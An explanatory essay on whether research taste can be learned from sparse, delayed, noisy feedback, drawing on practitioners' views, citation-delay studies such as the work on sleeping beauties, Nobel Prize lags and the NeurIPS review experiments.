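# Sparse, Delayed and Noisy Feedback on Research Value, and Whether Research Taste Can Be Learned From It

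## Why learning research taste depends on feedback

Research taste is the judgement that guides open-ended research choices, from which problem to pursue to which experiment to run next. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, used the term more narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a broader skill that includes picking problems worth solving, judging whether a result is believable and knowing when to abandon an approach. It lists this skill as something people still do better than Anthropic's models. People develop taste over years of work, and AI developers would like to train it into their systems. Either way, the learner has to find out how earlier choices turned out, which can take a long time in research.

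How long feedback takes depends on the choice. Suppose a doctoral student spends a year studying whether a small language model can detect its own arithmetic mistakes. One morning she picks a control, a set of correct sums to mix in with the wrong ones. If she picks badly, the results look odd that evening, and by the next day she knows to redesign the test. Feedback on her decision to study arithmetic mistakes, rather than how models store facts, takes much longer. The paper takes a year to write, and several more years may pass before anyone can see whether other people built on it. She never learns what a year spent on stored facts would have produced.

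### The argument and who makes it

A label, in the vocabulary of machine learning, is an observed outcome from which a learner can tell how good an earlier choice was. The argument that taste is hard to learn rests on the supply of labels, and it goes like this:

1. Judgement improves through labels on past choices.
2. Labels on research directions are few, late, noisy and confounded.
3. No cheaper source teaches the same lesson.
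4. So people and machines alike are slow to learn which research directions are good.

People who make the argument usually leave out the claim that no cheaper source exists, and most of the disagreement turns on it.

Olah wrote that testing whether an idea is good often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) later compared a novice's intuition to a neural network at the start of training, which starts with poor settings and needs a lot of varied, high-quality data that research does not supply. Feedback on an experiment's design can arrive within hours or a day, but feedback on whether the idea behind it was good can take months, and feedback on a major strategic direction can take years. He thinks taste is largely learned and that each part of it improves at the rate its feedback arrives, so a beginner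 should expect to become skilled at designing experiments well before choosing projects.

The machine learning researcher Daniel Paleka applies the same reasoning to AI systems in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*. He expects laboratories that want an automated researcher with better ideas to use reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the whole path from idea through code and experiment to result, rather than wait for conceptual advances in machine learning. The reward then has to reflect which ideas were good, and evidence of that is sparse and arrives long after the idea.

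In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) present a system that uses a team of AI agents to turn a human's hypothesis into a draft paper in machine learning theory. They contrast it with AutoResearch, in which an agent edits a single training file, gets five minutes per run and receives an automatic score. They argue that academic research has no such bounded domain, short feedback loop or automatic objective, and that the significance of a result may become clear only years later. They conclude that software can often check whether a particular step is correct, but that no single automatic reward can yet score the value of the whole, so they rely on people to judge that.

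These writers are practitioners, and none of them measured how fast anyone's taste improves. Their claim that it improves slowly rests on their experience and on the reasoning about labels. That reasoning is worth examining closely because "poor feedback" covers several different problems.

### Delay, sparsity, noise and confounding

Delay is the time between making a choice and getting feedback on it. Delay alone is less harmful than it sounds because it postpones feedback without making it less frequent. A laboratory that starts a project every month and learns each outcome ten years later gets no feedback for the first decade, then gets it every month. But that feedback is less relevant because it concerns the field as it stood ten years earlier. The remedy is to shorten the delay or use a proxy, an early and easily obtained measure that stands in for the later outcome.

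Feedback is sparse when there are few labels, even if each one arrives quickly. A researcher who finishes one project a year and gets a verdict on it the next day has only ten labels after ten years. She can get more feedback by running more and smaller projects, learning from other people's projects, or getting more information out of each project.

Noise is the part of an outcome that comes from chance. For example, a good research direction can fail because a rival publishes a week earlier, or a poor one can succeed because of a laboratory accident. Averaging removes noise if there are enough labels. Reliability is the share of variation in research outcomes that reflects quality rather than luck, and it has to be measured.

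Confounding is the nastiest of these defects because more data does not help. It occurs when a third factor, such as fame or funding, moves both the choice and its outcome. A famous laboratory may get first pick of the fashionable directions and also collect more citations for whatever it publishes. Anyone who studies the record will then think better of fashionable directions than they deserve. A little notation shows why averaging fails. Write the outcome of project $i$ as

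$$y_i = q + b + e_i$$

where $q$ is the quality of the choice, $b$ is the boost from fame and $e_i$ is luck, with variance $\sigma^2$. The average over $n$ projects has a luck term with variance $\sigma^2/n$, which shrinks towards zero as the projects pile up. The boost $b$ stays the same size throughout. To remove it, the learner has to compare choices made by equally famous laboratories, or assign the choices at random.

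These defects also occur together in places where feedback is much faster than in academic science. In *Athanor* (2026), a paper on automating research into post-training (the stages of training that follow a language model's initial pretraining), an agent proposes a training recipe, sees a benchmark score and keeps the change if the score improves. The agent has no quick proxy for that score, because the stages of post-training optimise losses on different scales, so no intermediate measurement is comparable across runs. The score is also noisy, because a benchmark has a finite number of questions, and two recipes of nearly equal merit can be ranked in the wrong order. A recipe's effect also depends on the model it started from, so an agent that ignores the starting point may attribute the model's merits to the recipe, which is confounding. A longer benchmark would reduce the ranking errors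 but not the confounding, which the agent needs a record of each model's full lineage to address.

### How many projects it takes to tell

To see how much sparsity and noise matter, suppose 20% of projects in a field succeed, and one researcher picks so well that 30% of hers do. Her success rate is 50% higher than the field's, which is a big advantage. How many projects would she have to finish before we could detect it?

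The conventional standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. Such a test raises a false alarm one time in twenty when no difference exists, and it catches a real difference of the stated size four times in five. With the normal approximation, and with 1.96 and 0.84 as the matching points on the normal curve, the number of projects is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} + 0.84\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7}}{0.3 - 0.2}\right)^2 \approx 137.$$

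At three projects a year, that is about 46 years. She would retire at roughly the moment the evidence came in.

Several of the assumptions make this estimate too pessimistic. The 5% test suits a journal, but a researcher deciding whether to trust her own hunches can act on much weaker evidence. If she starts at even odds between a 20% and a 30% success rate, and the true rate is 30%, each finished project multiplies the odds in favour of 30% by about 1.03 on average (a geometric average). She reaches three to one after about 39 projects, or 13 years. The estimate also assumes a gap of only ten percentage points. Someone whose projects succeed 40% of the time would pass the original test after 36 projects, or 12 years. Finally, the calculation reduces each project to a pass or a fail and assumes she learns only from her own projects.

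Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The calculation treats the field's 20% as known exactly, and every label as correct and available on the day the project ends. If one label in five is wrong, for successes and failures alike, the two rates look like 32% and 38%, and the same test needs about 490 projects. The calculation also tests only whether she is better than average. To learn which kinds of project to choose, she has to split her record into smaller groups.

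Confounding is worse than an increase in the number because it can lead her to a false conclusion. If her institution's name lifts her success rate from 20% to 30%, her record will pass the test just as easily as if better choices had lifted it. She will then be very confident that her choices are better than other people's, even if they are not.

### Where cheaper labels might come from

Most practical advice on taste suggests ways to get labels without waiting for the outcomes of one's own projects. Nanda mainly suggests finding a mentor, since someone experienced can say within minutes whether an idea looks promising. He likens this to supervised data, in contrast to the slow trial and error of doing the research oneself. He advises students to predict the mentor's answer before asking and to study the cases where they guessed wrong. Olah similarly suggests writing down a list of ideas,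 having a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discussing the disagreements. Rating twenty ideas in an afternoon gives as many labels as about seven years of projects at three a year. Olah also points out that a researcher who brainstorms seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tries, and that other people will eventually try some of the rest and publish the results.

There is some evidence that these labels are of poor quality. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by a language model, with four researchers reading each proposal. On first reading, held-out researchers agreed with a colleague's preference between two proposals 53% of the time, which is about chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised judgements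 made with strong confidence, but only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion were in this group, so the less noisy labels were also sparser.

This doesn't rule out using mentors' judgments as labels. The raters had six months to four years of experience in AI safety, so many were probably junior to the mentors Nanda has in mind. One model wrote all the proposals, and those that answered the same prompt may have differed little in merit. When a rater's scores for two such proposals differed by at least two points out of five, agreement reached 83%, though on only 19 comparisons. Still, the figures measure whether researchers agree with one another, which doesn't establish that their judgments are correct.

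Some researchers suspect that mentors' own commitments often bias their judgments of research ideas. Olah's note quotes Christian Szegedy, who said that most of his errors came from listening to the criticisms of respected mentors and that most of his best work began as ideas others had called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov advised junior researchers not to listen to established ones, because they have their own agendas. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warned of survivorship bias, since people who defied their mentors and failed seldom get to give advice. If the sceptics are right, mentors' commitments confound their ratings, and polling more mentors from the same school would only repeat the error.

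Nanda also replies that researchers can learn far more from an outcome than whether the project succeeded. A failed project may show that the dataset was too small, that the effect was real but weak, or that the question was badly posed. He recommends writing down predictions in advance, keeping a research log and asking afterwards whether the result came from luck, execution or a fundamental judgement call. This is good advice and surely helps with sparse feedback. But a researcher who writes a post-mortem is assessing her own judgement, and she cannot rerun the project with one decision changed to check her explanation.

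Paleka suggests shortening the loop by training AI systems to do time-consuming research tasks, such as turning instructions into code, running and monitoring experiments, and spotting bugs and anomalies in the data. He argues that laboratories can do this without inventing anything new in machine learning, because each task comes with plentiful labels. If such help let the researcher in the example finish nine projects a year, she would reach 137 in about 15 years. But it would shorten only the time between having an idea and seeing a result, not the further wait until the field finds out whether the result was worth having.

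How much that wait matters depends on how much of research consists of choices with slow feedback. Anthropic says that ideas on the scale of a new paradigm arrive years apart and that most progress in AI is incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, a system could contribute a great deal with little taste in choosing research directions, although that taste would be no easier to learn. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could produce the judgement needed to choose problems.

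Nanda thinks good judgement is a fairly general skill, so getting better at one part of research taste often helps with the others. If that holds across choices with quick and slow feedback, researchers could improve at the slow ones by practising on the quick ones. He offers this claim from experience, without a test. Machine learning seems a natural place to test it, because an experiment there can finish in minutes.

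## How long research can wait for recognition

Citations are the most widely used label on research. If other researchers build on the doctoral student's paper about arithmetic mistakes, they cite it, and databases count such citations for millions of papers. The first citations may come within a year, but the full count takes decades to build up. A few papers get almost no citations for half a century before many researchers take them up.

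### The usual citation curve

Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2015) found in *Attention decay in science* that a paper's yearly citations usually rise for a few years, peak, and then fall quickly. The fall has become steeper over the decades, but the steepening mostly disappears when a paper's age is measured by the number of papers published since, instead of in years. They conclude that researchers have limited attention and that new papers compete with old ones for it.

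Fields differ widely in how quickly papers gain recognition. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (2018) followed Italian papers published in 2001 for up to eight years. In biology, chemistry, clinical medicine and physics, citations peaked in the second year after publication. In engineering, earth science and especially mathematics, yearly citations were highest at the end of the period. The paper nonetheless argues that two years of citations are enough to judge impact in the faster fields and three in the slower ones, except mathematics.

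*The Journal Impact Factor* (2018) is much less encouraging. Over a 30-year window, the first two years captured only 16% of citations in physics, 15% in biomedical research, 8% in social science and 7% in psychology. Part of the disagreement arises because an eight-year record misses the citations that arrive in the following 22 years. The rest comes from the difference between totals and rankings. A two-year count can hold a small share of a paper's eventual citations and still rank papers correctly if later citations arrive in proportion to early ones.

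*Groups of Highly Cited Publications* (2013) lengthened the citation window step by step and checked how many of the most cited papers stayed on the list. It took three to four years in physics, and five or more in mathematics, before at least 80% of the list survived the next step. A list that may still lose up to a fifth of its papers is good enough for judging a large institution, but unreliable for a researcher who wants to know which two of ten finished projects were good.

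### Sleeping beauties

In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, Van Raan (2004) reported that while evaluating research he often heard scientists with few citations say their work was ahead of its time. He called this the Mendel syndrome, after Gregor Mendel, whose 1865 paper on plant hybrids went unrecognized for 34 years. To find out how often the claim is true, Van Raan searched about 20 million articles for "sleeping beauties", papers that go almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attract attention.

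He used three criteria:

- The length of the sleep, which he set at between five and ten years.
- The depth of the sleep. A paper in deep sleep received at most one citation a year on average, and one in lighter sleep between one and two.
- The strength of the awakening, meaning the number of citations in the four years after the sleep ended.

Of the roughly one million papers published in 1988, 48 were rarely cited for ten years and then received more than 20 citations in the next four. Another 311 did the same after being cited somewhat more often in the first ten years. Together they make up about 0.04% of the year's papers. Van Raan estimated that there are 100 to 1,000 less prominent cases a year, or 0.01% to 0.1% of papers. *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (Works in Progress, 2023) gives his rate as 0.01%.

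All of these rates depend heavily on the thresholds. Van Raan fitted an equation to his counts,

$$N \sim s^{-2.7} \, c_s^{2.5} \, c_w^{-6.6},$$

where $N$ is the number of sleeping beauties, $s$ the length of the sleep, $c_s$ the citations during it and $c_w$ the citations during the awakening. If the other two quantities stay fixed, doubling the length of the sleep divides the number of cases by about 6.5. Doubling the strength of the awakening divides it by about 97. Powerful awakenings are therefore extremely rare, and anyone who wants a higher or lower rate can get one by moving the bar slightly.

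His most extreme case was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with a proposed symmetry between types of particle. Nobody else cited it for about a decade. In 1995 the string theorist Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the phenomenon it described, a colleague remembered Romans's paper, and the paper received 64 citations over the next four years. Romans had worked at the same institute in Santa Barbara, which probably helped.

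### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a score that needs no thresholds. Plot a paper's citations year by year, and draw a straight line from the count in its publication year to the count in its peak year. In each year up to the peak, take the gap between the line and the actual count, and divide it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The sum is the beauty coefficient:

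$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\frac{c_{t_m} - c_0}{t_m}\, t + c_0 - c_t}{\max\{1, c_t\}}.$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations $t$ years after publication and $t_m$ is the peak year. If a paper's yearly citations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, the line passes through 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 0. Every divisor is 1, and $B$ is 20. A paper with citations of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 matches the line exactly and scores 0. With citations of 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 10, the gaps in years 1 to 4 shrink to 0, 2, 4 and 6, the divisor in those years is 2, and $B$ drops to 6, so even a few early citations remove most of the score. The awakening year is the one in which the count lies farthest from the line. In the first example, that is year 4, just before the burst.

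Ke and colleagues computed $B$ for 384,649 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society and 22,379,244 papers from Web of Science, a database covering most research fields. All had at least one citation. Most papers scored low, but the scores ranged continuously up to 11,600 with no separate peak for sleeping beauties, which suggests that delayed recognition is a matter of degree.

They also checked whether simpler processes could produce such scores. The highest real score in the physics data was 1,722. When they shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's total and the chronological order, the highest score was 30. A simulation of cumulative advantage, in which papers attract new citations in proportion to those they already have, also fell far short of the real range. Models of that kind favour papers that start early, so they don't easily produce a paper that starts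 late and still becomes highly cited.

Works in Progress took the 2015 results to raise van Raan's rate at least 100-fold, which would make sleeping beauties 1% of papers or more. This is an odd conclusion because the distribution of beauty coefficients has no natural cut-off. The top 1% of Web of Science papers starts at a coefficient of about 33. A paper that nobody cites through its seventh year, and that then peaks at ten citations in its eighth, scores 35, but few people would consider it a major work whose recognition was delayed. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that the coefficient has no parameters but leaves the user to choose the threshold.

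Physics, chemistry and mathematics were among the fields with the most high-scoring papers. Journals that cover all of science, such as *Nature* and *Science*, ranked third as a category. General medicine, surgery and statistics also appeared in the top 20. The ranking is based on each field's share of the top 0.1% of papers and does not adjust for how many papers the field publishes, so it favors large fields.

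The 15 highest-scoring papers include William Hummers and Richard Offeman's 1958 recipe for graphite oxide ($B$ = 10,769), which woke in 2007, and Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points ($B$ = 3,978), which woke in 2002. The 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete scored 2,258 and woke in 1994.

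### What ends the wait

Neglected research often gains recognition when an experiment becomes possible. Interest in graphite oxide took off with graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. In 1947, Philip Wallace calculated how electrons behave in such a layer, but physicists largely ignored the result until 2003, when Andrei Geim and Konstantin Novoselov found a way to make one, according to Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015). The same article describes five papers from 1951 to 1960 on how electrons hop between ions in magnetic crystals. Interest in them revived in 1994, after a team at Siemens discovered a large magnetic effect in the kind of crystal the papers discussed.

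The Einstein paper needed theory as well as equipment. John Bell showed in 1964 that its idea of hidden variables led to predictions that experiments could contradict. John Clauser and colleagues recast the test in 1969 to suit real apparatus, but the light polarisers of the 1970s were too inefficient for reliable results. Experiments with better lasers settled the matter against hidden variables in the early 1980s. (Machine learning has its own ideas that waited for hardware.)

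In other cases a different field finds a use for the work. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring papers in Web of Science, Ke and colleagues found that about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of how a small social group split drew little notice for nearly 30 years. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used his data to test a method for finding communities in networks, and network scientists adopted the data as a standard test case.

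Osamu Shimomura reported a green fluorescent protein from jellyfish in 1962 and later admitted that he had not known of any use for it. In 1994, Martin Chalfie and colleagues showed that it could serve as a visible marker inside living organisms, and it became a routine tool in cell biology. This success is weak evidence of Shimomura's judgement in 1962, because the use that made the protein valuable was somebody else's idea. Recognition that arrives after 30 years may reflect what other people did in the meantime as much as the original choice of problem.

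### Can the measure be trusted?

The literature has grown enormously, which inflates the scores of old papers. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) found that at the start of the twentieth century, only 10% to 20% of papers were cited within two years. By 2005 the figure was 80% in medicine, 60% in the natural sciences and engineering, and 55% in the social sciences. *Modeling a Century of Citation Distributions* (2008) found a striking rise in citations per paper since the late 1960s, except in the humanities. A paper from 1905 therefore got few early citations partly because most papers did, and its later peak is high partly because many more papers now exist to cite it.

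The formula for $B$ makes this worse. For a paper with no citations before its peak, $B$ equals $c_{t_m}(t_m - 1)/2$, so tripling the peak triples the score. The 15 highest-scoring papers fit the suspicion. They date from 1901 to 1958, yet 13 of them woke between 1994 and 2007. So many unrelated discoveries are unlikely to have become relevant in the same 14 years by coincidence. Some of the clustering arises because the score rewards long sleeps and the record ends in 2011, but growth in publishing probably accounts for some of it too. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that using $B$ to compare papers of different ages or disciplines may be problematic.

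Citations can also miss the use people make of an idea. Pearson's 1901 paper introduced what became principal component analysis, a way of summarising many variables in a few. Works in Progress points out that basic statistics courses already taught the technique by 2002, when citations to the paper took off. The original papers on Ronald Fisher's exact test and the Monte Carlo method also scored as sleeping beauties while scientists routinely used the methods. The Einstein paper caused a long argument with Niels Bohr and made a *New York Times* headline. Researchers knew the value of this work decades before citations reflected it, and textbooks would have given a learner a better and earlier label.

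Estimates of how long recognition takes also depend on the length of the citation record. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* measured the gap in years between sleeping beauties and the papers that woke them. The average gap rose from 16.0 to 27.9 years as the datasets got longer, staying at about half the length of the dataset. So there's no reliable figure for how long a typical sleeping beauty sleeps, and papers that are still asleep can't be distinguished from papers that deserve to be forgotten.

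*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) uses the coefficient to measure how long recognition takes for papers that open new areas. *Forsaking your own* (2025) applies it to Eugene Garfield's 1980 article on delayed recognition, which itself went largely unnoticed. The two methods nearly agree on when the article awoke, with the coefficient giving 2006 and van Raan's criteria giving 2007. But the revival, prompted by van Raan's 2004 paper, was weak, and the article's yearly citations never approached that paper's.

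### Prizes and patents

A Nobel Prize is a more considered label than a citation count, because a committee of specialists has judged the work, but it takes longer to arrive. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) measured the time from the publication of a discovery to the prize. Before 1940, 61% of physics prizes came within ten years and 11% took more than twenty. After 1985, only 15% came within ten years and 60% took more than twenty. Delays also grew in chemistry and medicine, where 18% and 9% of recent prizes came within ten years. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* reported that the lag has kept growing, with recent averages of 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine.

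Some of this delay is a queue, because the committee can honour only a couple of discoveries per field each year. If science produces more good ones than that, laureates wait even when everyone agrees about their work. Becattini and colleagues doubt this explanation, arguing that a growing supply of breakthroughs would include more exceptional ones on the scale of relativity. They don't see this, and they suspect that breakthroughs are becoming rarer. Either way, the wait for the prize overstates how long specialists needed to recognise the work. The ban on posthumous prizes has the opposite effect, making recorded waits shorter, since scientists who would have waited longest may die first.

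Some evidence suggests that uncertainty adds to the delay. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) compared discoveries that scientists observed before they understood them with discoveries that theory predicted first. Counting from when each discovery was complete, the Nobel committee took more than twice as long to reward the unpredicted ones. This count leaves out the time that theorists wait for confirmation. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s and waited about half a century to learn whether they were right. Experimenters found it in 2012, and the prize followed in 2013.

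When an inventor cites a scientific paper in a patent, the citation provides a label for practical use. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) looked at sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science. Patents cited some of them before other scientists took notice and others only afterwards, so the lag from paper to patent has no fixed relation to the lag in citations. *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* (2019) explores whether patent citations can serve as an early sign of delayed recognition. Even if they can, they help only in fields where people patent things, so the student with the paper on arithmetic mistakes may never get one.

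### What is missing after two, five and ten years

*The Journal Impact Factor* reports the share of 30-year citations that arrives in the first two years only, but a rough calculation extends this to later years. In psychology, yearly citations are fairly stable after publication. A constant rate would put 2/30, or about 7%, of the total in the first two years, which matches the observed figure. In physics, if citations fell by a constant 7.5% or so each year, 16% of the total would arrive in the first two years, 36% in the first five and 60% in the first ten. Citations to real physics papers peak in the second year and then decline faster than this, so the true shares at five and ten years are probably a little higher.

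| Share of 30-year citations still to come | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (5 and 10 years estimated) | 84% | about 60% | 30–40% |
| Psychology (5 and 10 years estimated) | 93% | about 83% | about 67% |
| Extreme sleeping beauties | nearly all | nearly all | nearly all |

These are totals for whole fields, to which heavily cited papers contribute the most. They also don't measure how well an early count predicts a later one, which is what matters to someone trying to learn from early counts.

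A learner who dismisses every paper still uncited after five years will seldom be wrong. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years, of which 52, or about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two. That count excludes papers that became well cited later. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), which also counted papers with a few early citations, put the chance at about one in a thousand.

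However, the mistakes fall disproportionately on work that needed an instrument nobody had built, or readers in a field that had not yet taken an interest. Someone who trained their taste on five-year labels would learn to avoid that kind of work.

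## How well early citations, attention and review scores predict later impact

A paper's full citation count can take decades to accumulate, but a learner can use earlier signals. Reviewers score grant proposals before the work begins and papers before they are published. Readers download a paper in its first week, and citations usually start within a year or two. Any of these signals could serve as a proxy if it tracked later impact closely enough. Nobody can measure research value directly, so most tests of these signals use later citations as the outcome and share the faults of citation counts.

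### Forecasting from early citations

A simple count of early citations is a poor guide to a single paper's future. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, found that physics papers with equal citations after five years ended up with widely different totals. They proposed forecasting from the shape of the citation curve instead. Their model has three ingredients:

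- Cumulative advantage. A paper's chance of a new citation is proportional to the citations it already has.
- Ageing. That chance fades over the years as later work absorbs the paper's ideas.
- Fitness. Papers differ in how strongly other researchers respond to them, whatever the reason.

Together these give the number of citations a paper has collected by time $t$ after publication:

$$c(t) = m\left(e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1\right).$$

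Here $m$ is the average number of references in a new paper, which they set to 30, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which climbs from 0 to 1 as time passes. Each paper has three parameters of its own. Relative fitness, $\lambda$, measures its importance compared with other papers. Immediacy, $\mu$, sets how soon its citations peak, and longevity, $\sigma$, sets how slowly they fade. In the long run $\Phi$ reaches 1, which leaves the paper's ultimate citations as

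$$c^{\infty} = m(e^{\lambda} - 1).$$

A paper's eventual citation total depends only on $\lambda$, however fast or slow it starts. The total is about 52 for $\lambda = 1$, 192 for $\lambda = 2$ and 573 for $\lambda = 3$. Wang, Song and Barabási checked this on papers with $\lambda$ near 1 from *Physical Review B*, *PNAS* and *Cell*, three journals with very different impact factors. The *Cell* papers gained citations faster at first than the physics papers, but the totals had nearly converged by year 20. When they instead grouped papers by their citations at year two, the totals diverged.

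A made-up example shows why the early count misleads. Two papers each have 44 citations after five years. The first has $\lambda = 1$ and has nearly finished collecting citations, with $\Phi = 0.9$. The second has $\lambda = 3$ but collects them slowly, with $\Phi = 0.3$. Their counts match because $\lambda\Phi$ is 0.9 for both, yet the first paper will end with 52 citations and the second with 573. A forecaster can tell them apart only by how the citations were spread over the five years, such as whether the yearly count is still rising, and this is hard to judge because yearly counts are noisy.

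A model fitted to the first five years of citations for each 1960s paper in the *Physical Review* journals gave a range for the paper's total 25 years later, and 93.5% of papers fell within their ranges. Three rival growth models underestimated more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations. But a well-calibrated range of two standard deviations either side should contain about 95% of papers however wide it is. The 93.5% figure therefore shows that the model's stated uncertainty was about right, but not that the ranges were narrow enough to tell a future classic from a middling paper.

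Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis. (This is a different Wang.) For 14.75% of papers, the fit produced a $\lambda$ above 10 and a $\mu$ above 5. A $\lambda$ of 10 implies about 660,000 citations, and a $\mu$ of 5, with time counted in years, implies that a paper needs about 148 years to gather most of them. Prediction errors for these papers were very large. They concluded that the model did worse than using a paper's short-term citations as the estimate of its long-term citations.

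The reply, *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), attributed the errors to overfitting. A curve with three adjustable parameters can fit random variation in a few years of data, and standard regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values, prevents this. The reply also maintained, contrary to the comment, that the model beat the simple count with or without regularisation.

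*Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) partly settles the dispute. It fitted several models to the first ten years of citations for 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968, then compared the forecasts with the real counts at year 50. It also sorted the papers into four groups by the shape of their citation histories. In the fastest group, 36% of the papers, the best forecast was that a paper would receive no more citations after year ten. In the other three groups, the 2013 model clearly beat that forecast, so each side was right about some of the papers. The test included only papers with at least ten citations within five years, which excluded about four in five papers from the same journals. It therefore left out most slow starters, including nearly all sleeping beauties.

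### Review scores at machine learning conferences

Reviewers judge papers within months, before most have any citations. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice measured how much these judgments depend on chance by sending the same papers to two separate committees.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as programme chairs. Two committees reviewed the same 166 papers. Both accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%). Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 37.5%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

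In 2021 the conference was more than five times as large. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe repeating the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them (23.0%, against 35.1% for random decisions), and again about half of the accepted list would have changed with a new committee. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that growth had made reviewing noisier. The 23.0% counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, and without those papers the rate is 26.6%. Many disagreements were close calls, and the rate falls to 16.0% if decisions that a committee had marked as open to change are counted as agreements.

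The two committees' average scores for a paper correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. Under simple assumptions, this correlation is the reliability of a committee's average score, so a little over half of the variation in these averages reflects qualities a second committee would also see, and the rest depends on which reviewers read the paper.

Cortes and Lawrence also split each reviewer's score into the quality that all reviewers perceive (estimated variance 1.28), the reviewer's harshness or generosity (0.24), and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper (1.27). Once they removed harshness, private opinion accounted for half of the variation in a typical score. They considered this consistent with the correlation between committees. But a committee has at least three reviewers per paper, and averaging three scores should raise the reliability to $1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3)$, or 0.75, well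 above the observed correlation of 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's reviews and converge, which would inflate the estimated variance of shared quality.

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly, and both would be wrong. So they also looked up how many citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Reviewers had given each paper a quality score, a yes-or-no judgement of its potential impact, and a rating of their own confidence.

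| What reviewers rated | Correlation between the two committees | Correlation with later citations, accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the paper | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Potential for major impact | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Among the 414 accepted papers, the quality score had no detectable relation to citations, although it was the main basis for acceptance and the rating on which committees agreed most. Reviewers' confidence predicted citations best. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, and clear writing would also help a paper get cited.

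They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among these the quality score correlated with citations at 0.22. They concluded that reviewers are good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

### How selection hides a correlation

Part of the gap between 0.22 and 0.05 is a statistical artefact called restriction of range, which would appear even if reviewers judged good and bad papers equally well. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, so their scores vary little, while luck, timing and everything else that affects citations vary as much as ever. The same underlying relation between scores and citations therefore produces a weaker correlation.

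If $R$ is the correlation over all papers, and selection shrinks the spread of scores to a fraction $u$ of its full size, the correlation within the selected group is

$$r = \frac{uR}{\sqrt{1 - R^2 + u^2R^2}},$$

provided that the relation is a straight line with the same scatter all along it. Suppose that scores follow a normal curve and that the conference accepts exactly the top quarter. Accepted papers then keep 49% of the full spread in scores and rejected papers keep 73%. An overall correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.22 among the rejected papers, which matches the data, and as 0.15 among the accepted ones.

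The observed 0.05 has a standard error of 0.049, so it is about two standard errors below 0.15. Restriction of range explains about 0.07 of the 0.17 drop, and chance may explain some of the rest. Reviewers may well be worse at ranking good papers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the two raw correlations suggest. A correlation of 0.30 over all submissions would still leave about 91% of the variation in logged citations unexplained.

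The same effect makes it harder to pick out the best papers than the acceptable ones, since the top candidates differ less. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers its 2021 committees chose for talks or special mention, one committee would have accepted 29 of the duplicated papers and the other 25, with three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that this selection improves on random picking by only 8%, compared with 35% at the real acceptance rate. Reviewers' labels are therefore noisiest for exceptional work, which someone learning taste would most like to recognise.

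### Newer evidence from machine learning

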